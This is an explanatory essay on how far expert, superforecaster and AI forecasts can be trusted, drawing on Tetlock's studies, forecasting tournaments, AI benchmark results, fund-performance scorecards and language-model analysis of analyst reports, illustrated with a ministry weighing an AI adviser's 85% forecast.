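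Tetlock compared the experts with several baselines. The experts easily beat a group of Berkeley undergraduates. They barely beat a "chimp" that gives each of the three outcomes a one-third chance, and many individual experts did worse than chance (Kokotajlo 2019, *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*). Specialists struggled to beat well-informed experts from other fields, and years of experience made no difference. Simple rules that projected the recent past forward beat the experts, and statistical models that predicted each series from its own history and from related series beat the experts by a wide margin.

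### Knowledge lost to overconfidence

In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Tetlock called overconfidence the study's major finding. When the experts were 90% confident that something would happen, it happened about 70% of the time. Events they gave little or no chance of happening occurred about 15% of the time.

Overconfidence alone can make a knowledgeable forecaster score like a guesser. If events forecast at 90% happen 70% of the time, the average Brier score is

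$$0.7 \times 0.1^2 + 0.3 \times 0.9^2 = 0.25$$

which is exactly the score for answering 50% every time. The same forecaster would have scored 0.21 by saying 70%. So a near-chance score doesn't prove that a forecaster knows nothing. An overseer who has the forecaster's record can recover some of the knowledge by reading 90% as 70%.

Applying the same correction in log-odds would turn the ministry's 85% into about 66%, which is probably still too high. Many confident forecasts predict that things will stay as they are, which is usually right, but the memo predicts a change. Tetlock says in the interview that people expect more change in the short term than occurs.

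Style of thinking was the one trait that separated better experts from worse ones. Tetlock called the two styles "hedgehogs" and "foxes", names he borrowed from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs know one big thing and apply it everywhere, while foxes combine many small things they know and distrust grand theories. Foxes had better calibration and better discrimination. When events surprised them, foxes adjusted their beliefs by 59% of the amount that Bayes' rule required, compared with 19% for hedgehogs. If a surprise should have lowered a forecast from 80% to 50%, a typical fox would have lowered it to about 62% and a typical hedgehog to about 74%.

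The average of all the hedgehogs' forecasts was more accurate than 95% of individual hedgehogs and about as accurate as the average of the foxes' forecasts. The hedgehogs' big ideas differed, so averaging partly cancelled out their extreme errors, a benefit a ministry doesn't get if it consults only one hedgehog.

Tetlock sorted the experts by their answers to a questionnaire, so this result compares types of experts rather than types of arguments. But it should still worry anyone who judges forecasts by their arguments, because a writer can easily make a coherent case by applying one idea consistently.

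The media made the problem worse. Tetlock found that the qualities they prize in pundits are associated with poor judgment. He explains this with a television producer choosing between two guests. One has a confident story about a coming fundamentalist coup in Saudi Arabia. The other describes some sources of instability and some strong forces against change, and concludes that the status quo will probably continue. The producer picks the first, so viewers mostly hear from people who, on average, forecast worse than the duller experts. The producer has selected for persuasiveness before the audience hears anything, as a system does when it forwards the best of ten drafts.

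Some of the weaker forecasters said they had nearly been right. Others said they had made the right mistake, since it is better to warn of a disaster that doesn't come than to miss one that does. Tetlock adjusted the scores to allow for such claims, but the gap between hedgehogs and foxes remained. A better defence is that the experts had little at stake in the survey and probably answered many of the questions without much thought.

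### How the choice of questions changes the result

The economist Bryan Caplan objected that the study's questions were unfair to the experts. All three answers to a typical question were plausible, so experts got no credit for ruling out implausible outcomes, such as growth of a million per cent. An expert could know a great deal about what can't happen and still score no better than a guesser on such questions.

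A made-up example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose an expert scores 0.24 on 100 hard questions, half of which come true, while a guesser who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Suppose we then add 100 questions like whether Iceland will build a nuclear weapon, and the expert correctly says no to all of them. The expert's average falls to 0.12 and the guesser's stays at 0.25, although the expert knows no more about the hard questions than before. The expert also comfortably beats the base rate, because 25% of all the events now happen and always forecasting 25% scores 0.1875.

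An overseer should therefore ask how an adviser scored on questions where informed people disagreed. Whether a government will fall within three years is such a question, so success on questions like the one about Iceland is little evidence that the memo is accurate.

The encyclopedia that counts 28,000 predictions in Tetlock's study describes the experts as no more accurate than random guessing. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, write that the study never showed this and that reviewers often exaggerated how badly the experts did. They still hold that experts had trouble beating base rates on changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators. The ministry's question concerns a change of leader, so the correction does little to support the memo.

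### The tournament of 2011–2015

The US intelligence community then tested whether anyone could do better. Its research agency, IARPA, ran a tournament from 2011 to 2015 in which five university-based teams and a control group answered hundreds of questions about world politics. Most questions concerned events between a month and a year away, and the organisers chose them so that a reasonable forecast would be between 10% and 90%. The Good Judgment Project, run by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, recruited thousands of volunteers and won. Its combined forecasts beat the control group's by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second. Kokotajlo interprets these percentages as reductions in Brier score.

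Individual forecasters also did much better than chance. On the second year's questions, giving every option equal odds scored 0.53 on Brier's original scale, which runs from 0 (best) to 2 (worst). The middle of the field scored roughly 0.32, the same as someone who makes forecasts with 80% confidence and is right 80% of the time. The best individual scored 0.14.

These forecasters had an easier task than the experts in Tetlock's first study, because they looked months ahead instead of years and could revise their forecasts as news came in. They also had more help. The project gave some of them about an hour of training in probability, and placed some in teams that shared news and argued over the evidence. Teams were on average 23% more accurate than individuals.

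Each year the project named the most accurate 2% of its volunteers *superforecasters*. Across the whole pool, the correlation between a forecaster's accuracy in one year and the next was 0.65, which is further evidence of skill. By the shrinkage formula, someone who was two standard deviations better than average one year should be about 1.3 standard deviations better the next.

About 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next. That is more than expected from a correlation of 0.65, which would keep only about 27% of the top 2% in place the next year if accuracy followed a bell curve in both years. One likely reason is that the project put its superforecasters together in special teams, where they could help one another. If so, the teams explain part of their continued success, and a superforecaster working alone might do less well.

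In a class that Edge (2015) published, Tetlock listed four main causes of the project's success: choosing the right people, letting them interact, training them, and an "extremizing" algorithm, which moves the group's average forecast further from 50%. If ten people each hold a different piece of evidence for an event and each says 70%, someone with all ten pieces would be more confident than any of them. An overseer should therefore often move a single expert's forecast towards the base rate but may need to move the average of many independent forecasts away from it. Ten runs of one AI model mostly share the same evidence, so there is much less reason to adjust their average this way.

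Tetlock's team reported that the project beat the internal prediction market of intelligence analysts, who had classified information, by 25% to 30%. People often cite the tournament as proof that amateurs beat these analysts, but *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a review of such claims, now credits the project's best method of combining forecasts, where it had earlier credited the superforecasters. So the result doesn't show that any one superforecaster knew more than the analysts did.

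### Who should be able to predict what

Academic credentials are a much weaker guide to accuracy than the scored forecasts that earned the superforecasters their status. In 2023 Igor Grossmann and colleagues published two tournaments in which social scientists predicted monthly changes in American society over a year, including political polarization, life satisfaction and racial bias. The 86 teams in the first tournament all received historical data on their topic. On average they were no more accurate than simple statistical models, such as assuming that a measure would stay at its historical mean, or than the combined forecasts of 802 members of the public. Teams did better if they had published on the topic, relied on past data and used simpler models.

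Kahneman and the psychologist Gary Klein offered an explanation for results like these in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). Klein had studied firefighters with excellent instincts, and Kahneman had studied professionals with poor ones. They agreed that people can trust an expert's intuition if two conditions hold. The environment must be regular enough that the cues an expert can observe are reliably related to what happens next, and the expert must have had enough practice, with feedback, to learn those relationships.

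Weather forecasters meet both conditions, since they work with stable physics and find out the next day whether it rained. Firefighters see many fires and soon learn how each one developed. A political analyst who predicts the fall of governments three years ahead meets neither condition, because coalitions, constitutions and personalities differ between cases, and thirty years of such forecasts allow only ten cycles of prediction and result. Kahneman and Klein thought there were almost no valid cues for long-term political forecasts or for forecasts of individual share prices.

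The conditions also imply that some political questions are much easier to forecast. For an election two weeks away, forecasters have polls, which have a fairly stable relationship with results, and thousands of past elections to learn from. Forecasting whether a bill that has passed one chamber will pass the other is similar. Forecasts are likely to be near chance when outcomes depend on many people reacting to one another over a long period, with few comparable cases and slow feedback. "Politics" is therefore too broad a category for an overseer to use.

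Mellers and colleagues recognised that the tournament had several features that usually go with poor expert performance, including a changing environment, long delays before feedback and reliance on subjective judgment, but they still found stable skill among the forecasters. Short questions with regular scores probably gave the forecasters some of the feedback that ordinary analysts lack.

AI changes the second condition, practice with feedback, more than the first, regular patterns to learn. A developer can train a model on thousands of resolved questions in a few days, which is more feedback than a human analyst gets in a career. But neither people nor AI can learn a pattern that doesn't exist, and politics is irregular for both. AI's advantage should be greatest where there are real patterns that people had too little time or practice to find.

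### Ten and twenty-five years ahead

In his first study, Tetlock found that both specialists and generalists were less accurate about events further in the future. The study offered little evidence on forecasts beyond five years, but in 1988 and 1997 Tetlock had also asked some experts to forecast the next 10 and 25 years. The outcomes of the last of these forecasts became known in 2022.

Tetlock and colleagues chose subjects that change slowly, to give the experts a fair chance. They asked whether particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers, backed by a test explosion, and whether national borders would change. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons but not at predicting border changes. Accuracy also fell faster with time for borders, where specialists had no advantage in shorter-range forecasts.

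This is some of the only direct evidence on political forecasts over decades, and it is weak. Tetlock and colleagues list small samples, crude measures of expertise, a flawed probability scale and a rushed schedule among its faults. The result also depends on a few events. The specialists' advantage grew when the forecasts were rescored as if Iran had acquired nuclear weapons before 2022, and disappeared when they were rescored as if a nuclear war had occurred.

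The study does suggest that distance in time is only part of the problem. Specialists can watch a country build reactors and enrich uranium over several years, whereas a government can fall because of a scandal that nobody has heard of yet. In Kokotajlo's summary, geopolitical events seem somewhat predictable up to about two years ahead and much harder to predict at five, ten or twenty. On that view, the ministry's three-year question falls in the range where forecasters' skill is running out.

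### AI forecasters against skilled humans

AI systems have improved at forecasting very quickly. In 2025 Janna Lu tested leading models on 464 questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus and found that they were still significantly less accurate than superforecasters. The forecaster Robert de Neufville held a similar view that year but withdrew it in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). He had come to think that subjective judgment matters less in forecasting than it seemed to. People often rely on judgment because a full analysis would take too long, but an AI can do the full analysis. De Neufville works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, whose system read election results in Amharic from Ethiopian government documents to answer one question.

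The Forecasting Research Institute reported in July 2026 that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench. The benchmark consists of "dataset" questions, about numbers in public databases such as share prices or counts of armed clashes, and "market" questions, which come from prediction platforms and often concern one-off events. AI had matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May, and in July Cassi's system became the first to rank above their median on market questions too.

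"Indistinguishable" here means that the test didn't detect a difference in accuracy, though a modest one could still exist. For Cassi's system, the p-value was 0.41, meaning that if there were no true difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in that direction 41% of the time. For the xAI and Google DeepMind systems, the p-values were between 0.14 and 0.16.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* makes several objections to the comparison. The human forecasts date from a single round in 2024, so the institute has to adjust statistically for the AI systems having answered different questions. The superforecasters also worked largely alone and updated little, and the tournament had shown that teams do better. Some "market" questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, are really database questions. Some systems may also be copying. An older model, GPT-4.5,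 gave forecasts that correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it had been shown. *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, also from Good Judgment, adds that AI developers get many attempts at the benchmark. The first two objections are sound, and the institute itself says that its extrapolation from 2024 becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

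Metaculus's FutureEval tournaments avoid both of those problems. In the spring 2026 season, ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions as the bots, at nearly the same time. The professionals could read and discuss one another's forecasts, but the bots could not see what the professionals had written. Metaculus picked the ten best bots using a separate set of questions, so that luck on the shared questions would not affect the choice.

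The score for each yes-or-no question is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bot team's probability for the actual outcome to the professionals' probability for it. Zero means a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better. The last column of the table converts each average score into an example in which the professionals gave the actual outcome a 60% probability.

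| Season | Bot team's score | Bots' probability if professionals said 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | 54% |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | 55% |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | 50% |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | 49% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 59% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 60% |

*Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reported the spring result, and *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported the summer one. The summer gap has a two-sided p-value of 0.935, so there is no sign of a real difference. But the results varied so much from question to question that a true gap of about six points in either direction would also fit the data. In the table's example, the bots' probability could be anywhere from about 56% to 64%. Good Judgment's article cites the professionals' large lead on Metaculus as evidence against parity, but these two seasons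 have made that evidence outdated.

Only the best AI systems match the professionals. A team of all 274 bots in the summer season scored −12.08, about as far behind the professionals as the top bots had been in 2024. When Wilson ranked bots and professionals individually, four of the ten professionals finished above every bot. An official can't assume that the ministry's AI adviser is among the best just because it uses a recent model.

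FutureEval's questions also range well beyond politics, to subjects such as car deliveries, petrol prices and global temperatures. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) should eventually allow a more direct comparison. Bright Line Watch is a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, and it has published forecasts by three AI companies, with their reasoning, next to forecasts from experts and the Metaculus community. The expert forecasts cover only six events, though, so the comparison will be weak evidence by itself.

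### Differences between subjects

Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon (2026), in *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts*, offer one explanation for why a model does better on some subjects than others. They asked four models from early 2026, without search, to recall the outcomes of past betting questions in nine subjects, and then to forecast open ones. The models remembered elections and economics best. Models that accurately remembered events similar to a question generally gave forecasts closer to the market price.

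Forecasts were further from the market price when the model misremembered similar past events than when it didn't remember them at all. Bhaskara and colleagues looked at the ten most similar past events for each forecast. Each additional event that the model remembered wrongly, instead of partly correctly, went with a rise of about 0.02 in the squared distance between the forecast and the market price. Each event that it didn't remember at all went with a rise of about 0.007. They measured agreement with the market, not accuracy, and something other than the memory errors could explain the pattern, such as how much training text covers a subject. Still, the ministry has reason to check any precedents in the memo that the adviser supplied from memory, especially if the country gets little coverage in the languages the model knows best.

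AI forecasters may also do well on a subject only because a good market already exists. Good Judgment describes a *Financial Times* test on the US central bank's interest rate decisions since November 2024, in which an AI system did as well as the market but no better. According to its rationale for one meeting, the system relied heavily on market-based trackers. For the September 2025 meeting, superforecasters put the chance of a rate cut at 100% while the market was in the low 90s, and the company presents this as evidence that they have better judgment. It isn't very strong evidence, because moving from 92% to 100% on something that happens improves a Brier score by 0.0064, and the central bank meets only eight times a year. No deep market exists for whether a mid-sized country's government will fall by 2029, so the adviser would have no price to copy.

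Forecasters have been unusually bad at predicting the progress of AI. Alexander notes that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In the summer of 2026, they put the chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year at 5%, and AI solved one. One miss proves little, but repeated misses in the same direction suggest a shared error. Forecasters who start from base rates and expect little change will do well in most fields but badly in one that is accelerating.

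About a year before Alexander's article, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. One such question is how likely a stock market crash would be if the Democrats won an election. Officials often need answers to conditional questions, because they want to know what would happen if they adopted a policy. A good score on ordinary questions therefore doesn't show that an AI's policy advice is equally reliable.

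How well human crowds forecast also varies by subject. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) summarises an analysis of about one million resolved questions, which found that forecasting platforms were generally well calibrated across 12 domains but systematically biased in some highly consequential ones. This finding concerns calibration, not discrimination, which is how well forecasts separate events that happen from those that don't.

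### From months to years

ForecastBench adds a new system to its main ranking 50 days after the system submits its forecasts, and a preliminary ranking can appear after about ten days. The spring FutureEval questions opened between January and April and resolved by May. Most of the evidence that AI systems match skilled human forecasters therefore comes from questions that resolve within weeks or months.

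Some of AI's strengths on these questions should still help with three-year forecasts. A system that can look up every comparable government since 1945 will produce a better base rate than an official working from memory, and base rates matter more as current news becomes less informative. Kokotajlo also notes that accuracy on some kinds of geopolitical question correlated with accuracy on others, which suggests a general skill.

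Other advantages will fade as the forecast range grows. Reading this morning's news faster than anyone else helps a system a lot on a question that closes next month, but little on one about 2029. Expecting no change is also a good strategy over six weeks but a worse one over three years. The results of Tetlock and colleagues suggest looking at short-range skill on the same subject, since accuracy held up better where specialists had already shown an advantage. If the adviser has beaten the base rate on many short-range questions about governments falling, that is modest evidence for its longer forecasts, whereas success in forecasting temperatures and car deliveries is hardly any evidence.

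Even if AI also matched the best human forecasters on three-year questions, both might barely beat the base rate. The July finding raises confidence in the best AI forecasters relative to people, but it doesn't show that a government's fate three years away is any more predictable.

The ministry doesn't have to wait until 2029 to learn something about the 85%, because a long forecast implies shorter ones. Tetlock and colleagues give the formula for a risk $f$ that stays the same in each of $T$ years:

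$$P = 1 - (1-f)^T$$

They cite evidence that people tend to underestimate how quickly such risks add up, and some forecasters hardly change their estimate when the period gets longer. If the risk is constant, the base rate of 30% over three years is about 11% a year, and the adviser's 85% is about 47% a year. The official can ask the adviser for the probability that the government will fall by the end of 2027. Suppose it answers 15%. To reach 85% by the end of 2029, a government that survived 2027 would then need an 82% chance of falling in the next two years. An election in 2028 might justify some of that increase, but the memo would need to include a reason why the government is so likely to lose it.

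## Evidence from financial markets

The choice of baseline is open to argument for political forecasts, but for the shares of a large company it is obviously the current price, which already combines the opinions of thousands of people who lose money when they are wrong. A sound argument about the company can fail to improve on that baseline at all.

Suppose a chipmaker's shares will be worth $100 in a year if its new factory succeeds and $40 if it fails, and traders put the chance of success at 90%. Ignoring interest and payment for risk, the shares cost 0.9 × $100 + 0.1 × $40, or $94. An analyst then publishes an excellent report which shows that the factory has a 90% chance of success. The facts and the conclusion are both right, but anyone who buys the shares because of the report should expect to make nothing. If $p$ is the correct probability and $m$ is the probability implied by the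 price, the expected profit per share is

$$(p - m) \times (\$100 - \$40)$$

A report that justified a probability of 95% would be worth $3 a share. A report that justified 80% would still sound like good news about the company, but its readers should sell because the shares would be worth only $88.

The hedge fund Situational Awareness bet heavily on the companies behind the AI build-out. Duprey (2026) recounts in *AI-Driven Hedge Fund Spends $49,315 a Day On Claude* that the fund lost a lot of money even though those companies kept growing very fast. One bad spell is weak evidence about the fund's skill, but it shows that being right about growth doesn't guarantee a profit.

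### Efficient markets and the cost of research

The efficient-market hypothesis generalises the chipmaker example. A market is efficient with respect to some information if nobody can use that information to earn more than the normal return for the risk they take. In a 1970 review, the economist Eugene Fama distinguished three forms of the hypothesis:

- In the weak form, prices already reflect all past prices, so studying charts is useless.
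- In the semi-strong form, prices reflect all public information, including company accounts, news and published research.
- In the strong form, prices reflect private information too.

The strong form is almost certainly false, since company insiders can profit from what they know, which is why the law restricts their trading. The semi-strong form matters most here because, if it holds, a report based on public sources can't help its readers beat the market, however well the analyst reasons.

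Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1980 that even the semi-strong form of the efficient-market hypothesis can't be exactly true if research costs money. If prices reflected all public information, nobody could profit from research, so nobody would pay for it, and the information would never reach prices. Prices must therefore stay wrong by enough to reward the people who correct them. If a fund manages $200 million and spends $2 million a year on research, it has to earn an extra 1% a year to cover the cost.

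AI makes research much cheaper. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, describes paying $8 for a forecast that took an AI system five minutes and cited 212 sources. Grossman and Stiglitz's reasoning implies that cheaper research leaves smaller errors in prices. The first investors to use a new system might do well, but once their rivals can buy a similar analysis for $8, it should be worth very little to a trader.

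An argument therefore deserves weight for what it adds to the baseline. For the ministry, the baseline is the 30% base rate plus whatever its officials already know. This is easier to improve on than a share price, because traders have not competed to correct it. A public poll might help predict whether a government will fall, even if it is useless for picking shares.

### How professional investors have done

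In 1933 Alfred Cowles studied the best individual records of stock market forecasters and concluded that they "more probably were results of chance". *Measuring the Managers* (Ganti, 2026) quotes this finding and reports only three years in the last 25 when a majority of actively managed US large-company funds beat the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large US companies. Managers of these funds choose investments instead of copying an index.

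The figures below come from S&P Dow Jones Indices, which earns money from its indexes and so has an interest in showing that they are hard to beat. *SPIVA® U.S. Mid-Year 2026* (Ganti, Flaherty and Didio, 2026) gives the most recent result, *Most stock-picking pros underperformed in 2025's market rollercoaster* (Ro, 2026) gives the three-, five- and twenty-year figures, and *SPIVA® Institutional Scorecard* (Ganti, Di Gioia and Flaherty) gives the ten-year figure.

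| Period | Active US large-company funds that trailed the S&P 500, after fees |
|---|---|
| First half of 2026 | 67% |
| 2025 | 79% |
| 3 years to end of 2025 | 67% |
| 5 years to end of 2025 | 89% |
| 10 years to end of 2025 | 86% |
| 20 years to end of 2025 | 93% |

The share of funds that trail the index tends to rise over longer periods because luck averages out, leaving the effect of any steady disadvantage. Suppose every fund's expected return is one percentage point a year below the index, and luck moves each year's result up or down by about three points. About 63% of funds would trail in a single year, 85% over ten years and 93% over twenty, which is close to the actual long-run figures.

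The scorecards count a fund as a failure if it closed or merged. Funds usually close after doing badly, so leaving them out would make the survivors look more skilled than the original group.

Good results also don't last. Ganti, Di Gioia and colleagues, in *U.S. Persistence Scorecard*, found that only 4.5% of the large-company funds that ranked in the top half in 2021 stayed there in each of the next four years, compared with the 6.25% expected by chance. The gap is only six funds out of 334, too small to show that past winners do worse than chance.

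In the same scorecard, funds may stay near the top because of their investment style rather than skill. Of the funds in the top half in 2023, 49% stayed there for the next two years, about twice the 25% expected by chance. With 338 funds, luck would be a very unlikely explanation if each fund's result were independent, but funds with the same style do well or badly together. Over the three years to the end of 2025, the fast-growing companies in the S&P 500 returned 29% a year and the cheaply priced ones 16%, so a fund that favoured growth companies could stay near the top without choosing well among them. Longer comparisons fit this explanation. Of the funds in the bottom half from 2019 to 2022, 58% were in the top half for the following three years, compared with 29% of the funds that had started in the top half.

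### Fees or lack of skill?

Active funds charge more than index funds, so a skilled manager could still trail the index after fees. Even before costs, the average actively invested dollar must earn about the market return, because all investors together own the whole market. One manager can beat the market only if another investor trails it, so managers could all be highly skilled and still fail to beat it on average.

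Fees don't explain most of the failures among large-company funds. Over ten years, 86% of mutual funds trailed the S&P 500 after fees and 78% trailed before them. The eight-point difference is only a rough measure of the effect of fees, because the before-fee figure covers 605 funds and the after-fee figure covers 937. Among accounts for large institutions, which pay lower fees, 87% trailed after fees and 82% before. About 37% of these accounts had closed, but even among the survivors, roughly 72% trailed before fees.

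Morningstar's *US Active/Passive Barometer Report* (2026) compares active funds with real index funds, which is fairer in one respect because index funds also charge fees. Only 13% of active US large-company funds survived and beat their index rivals over the ten years to June 2026. The success rate was 22% among the cheapest fifth and 9% among the most expensive fifth. Knowing a fund's fees would therefore help someone choose, although most of the cheapest funds also failed.

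Fees matter much more in some other markets. Of funds that buy bonds issued by New York's state and local governments, 14% trailed their benchmark over ten years before fees and 83% after fees. Those managers apparently improved on the benchmark, but fees took the gain from their investors. Some of the apparent skill may also be payment for risk, since Morningstar notes that active bond funds in the categories it follows tend to take more credit risk than index funds.

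Small companies are another partial exception. Before fees, the average institutional account invested in small US companies beat its index by about one percentage point a year, although 58% of such accounts trailed theirs. Fewer analysts follow small companies, so pricing errors may last longer. An overseer who hears that "nobody can beat the market" should therefore ask which market the claim refers to, and whether it refers to results before or after fees.

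### Signal in 1.2 million analyst reports

The strongest contrary evidence comes from the reports that sell-side analysts at banks and brokers write for investors. These reports usually contain an earnings forecast, a target price, a recommendation and several pages of argument. Lv (2025), in *Do Sell-side Analyst Reports Have Investment Value?*, tested whether the text predicts share returns better than the analysts' numbers alone.

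Lv collected 1,194,330 reports from 2000 to 2023 on companies in the S&P 1500, an index of large, medium and small US companies. A language model, LLaMA3-8B, converted each report into a list of 4,096 numbers that represents its meaning. Lv fitted a linear model to predict each company's return over the next 12 months from those numbers. Lv used the first five years only for training, and from 2005 onwards refitted the linear model every month on earlier data to make new predictions.

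To measure what the predictions were worth, Lv simulated buying, each month, the tenth of companies with the best average predictions over the previous year's reports and betting against the tenth with the worst. This portfolio gained an average of 1.04% a month, or about 0.68% after Lv adjusted for six well-known sources of return, such as company size and recent price rises. The adjusted return had a t-statistic (the estimate divided by its standard error) of 2.64. In a single test, a value above about 2 is unlikely to be due to chance. But researchers have tested hundreds of such strategies, and in 2016 Campbell Harvey and colleagues proposed requiring a t-statistic above 3 for new ones.

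In a regression that also included the analysts' changes to recommendations, earnings forecasts and target prices, only the prediction from the text was clearly related to later returns. The most valuable passages were about strategy and long-term prospects. They made up 15% of the text but contributed 41% of the portfolio's return relative to its risk, while financial analysis made up 37% and contributed 16%. Lv suggests that prices reflect financial data sooner. If so, the parts of a report that are easiest to check may be worth least to a trader, because other traders have already checked them.

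The effect is small for any single report. Companies whose reports scored in the top tenth beat similar companies by 3.75% over the next year, while those in the bottom tenth trailed by 0.56%. A typical company's yearly return might differ from its peers' by 30 percentage points in either direction. If so, a company in the top tenth would beat its peers about 55% of the time, and the correlation between predictions and returns would be about 0.04.

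### Could the language model have known the future?

LLaMA3-8B learned from text written up to March 2023, so it may have picked up what later happened to the companies in most of the reports. A 2010 report praising Apple's strategy might get a high score because the model's training data included Apple's later success. The linear model on top used only past returns, but that doesn't remove what the language model had already learned.

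Lv tested for leaked information by repeating the exercise with four language models and counting only the returns after each model's training data ended. Returns rose to between 1.59% and 2.70% a month, whereas they should have fallen if the original results had depended on leaked information. Lv also argues that leaked knowledge should have made the general descriptions of companies and industries especially predictive, which they were not.

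This makes leakage an unlikely explanation for the whole effect, but the test periods are short. Lv reports Sharpe ratios between 0.74 and 1.28 for the four models. For a portfolio like this one, which funds its purchases by short-selling other shares, the Sharpe ratio is the average yearly return divided by how much the return varies. Multiplying it by the square root of the number of years gives a rough t-statistic. The oldest model had about five and a half years of clean data, which gives a t-statistic between 1.7 and 3.0. LLaMA3 had about 15 months, which gives 1.4 at most. The four periods also overlap, so the results aren't independent. Trading costs would reduce the returns.

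### A statistical model is not a convinced reader

Lv's result doesn't mean that investors should believe a well-argued report. The linear model was trained on hundreds of thousands of reports and what happened afterwards, and the portfolio was spread over many companies, while a person who finds one report convincing has neither advantage.

They are probably also responding to different features of the text. Lv measured each report's tone by counting positive and negative sentences, and found that it predicted almost nothing. The strongest predictions came after bad news, sometimes in reports that lowered a recommendation while describing the shares as "an attractive long-term investment". Someone reading such a report would probably remember the downgrade. Lv also did not measure how good the arguments were. The 4,096 numbers reflect a report's subject as well as its author's reasoning,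 so the model might have learned that certain subjects tend to precede higher returns.

In the March 2025 draft, Lv attributed the returns mainly to investors overreacting to bad news. In the July draft, Lv instead emphasised that information about long-term prospects reaches prices slowly. Both explanations are plausible, and the portfolio's past returns are the same under either. An overseer can therefore use a scored record without first deciding which explanation is right.

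Ke (2024), in *Analysts' Belief Formation in Their Own Words*, used similar reports to predict analysts' mistakes. Ke matched 1.14 million reports with earnings forecasts, removed all digits from the text so that the model could not see the forecasts, and trained it to predict how far each forecast would miss. On new reports, the model explained between 8% and 30% of the variation in errors, depending on how far ahead the analysts were forecasting. This corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.3 to 0.55, far above the 0.04 estimated for returns in Lv's data. The difference makes sense because traders compete to remove predictable errors from prices, while nobody makes money directly by correcting an analyst's forecasts.

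For example, if analysts are usually too optimistic about companies that are launching a new product, a model can learn to lower their forecasts whenever a report discusses a launch. Ke found that short-term forecasts generally reacted too little to information. Long-term forecasts reacted too much to news about business operations, management and the wider economy, which analysts tend to describe more in words than in figures. Ke suggests that people give stories too much weight because they remember them better than statistics. Analysts may instead skew their forecasts to please the companies they cover. Ke can't rule this out, but errors were about equally predictable at large and small brokers, and for experienced and inexperienced analysts. The language model, Llama 3.1, was newer than the reports, so knowledge of later events may have affected the results here too.

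Ke's result suggests that an overseer with thousands of an adviser's memos and their outcomes could use the rationales differently, to learn which kinds of argument go with forecasts that are too high. The ministry's memo covers three years and relies on a story about a cabinet split, so it resembles the long-term, story-based material that analysts overreacted to. That is a reason to suspect that 85% is too high, though evidence about company earnings may not apply to governments.

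### A small edge, used many times

Investors can profit from very weak predictions if they make enough of them. The usual measure is the *information ratio*, which is the average return above a benchmark divided by how much that extra return varies. In 1989 Richard Grinold gave a rule for it, known as the fundamental law of active management:

$$IR \approx r \times \sqrt{N}$$

Here $r$ is the correlation between an investor's predictions and the outcomes, after subtracting what the benchmark already predicts, and $N$ is the number of independent bets in a year. The square root appears because expected profit grows in proportion to $N$, while the variation in profit grows only in proportion to $\sqrt{N}$, since good and bad luck partly cancel.

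If the correlation between forecasts and results is 0.05, an investor who predicts whether each share will beat the market is right 52.5% of the time. That is almost useless for a single bet. Over 400 bets, the investor should get about 210 right and 190 wrong, which is 10 more right than expected by chance. Luck typically moves the number right by about 10 as well, so the information ratio, which divides the expected lead by the typical effect of luck, is 0.05 × √400 = 1.

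| Independent bets | Information ratio at $r$ = 0.05 | Chance of finishing ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 52% |
| 25 | 0.25 | 60% |
| 100 | 0.5 | 69% |
| 400 | 1 | 84% |
| 1,600 | 2 | 98% |

The rule depends on the bets being independent, which is hard to achieve. If the results of any two bets have a correlation of $\rho$, then $N$ bets are worth only

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

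independent ones. With 400 bets and a correlation between them of just 0.05, this comes to about 19, and the information ratio falls from 1 to 0.22. A fund that buys 400 companies because it expects AI spending to keep rising has really made something closer to one large bet.

Even if the ministry's adviser writes memos with as much signal as Lv found in analyst reports, that signal can barely help with a single decision about one government. It could help a development bank that spreads loans over hundreds of countries and projects and can lend slightly more or less to each, provided a single global recession wouldn't make them all default.

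### Claims that AI systems beat the market

AI companies now say that their systems beat the market. In the summer of 2026, Alexander met a founder whose system had reportedly turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. Another founder reported beating the stock market by 25% with a *market-neutral* portfolio, which balances its bets so that a general rise or fall in share prices has little effect. Alexander links the first claim to the company Preseen and the second to FutureSearch. He believes both, but notes that the stock market result could be luck. Both are still the makers' own claims, and although the best AI systems' strong results on political and other forecasting questions make the claims more plausible, they don't establish them.

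The size of the gain is not enough to show skill. Turning $35 into $2 million takes about 16 doublings. A gambler who staked everything on each of 16 fair coin flips would achieve that about once in 65,000 attempts, so if enough people tried, someone would probably succeed by luck. If the system made thousands of small, separate bets, the same gain would be overwhelming evidence of skill. It would still not show that the system could invest a billion dollars, because a strategy that starts with $35 can exploit pricing errors too small to matter to a large fund.

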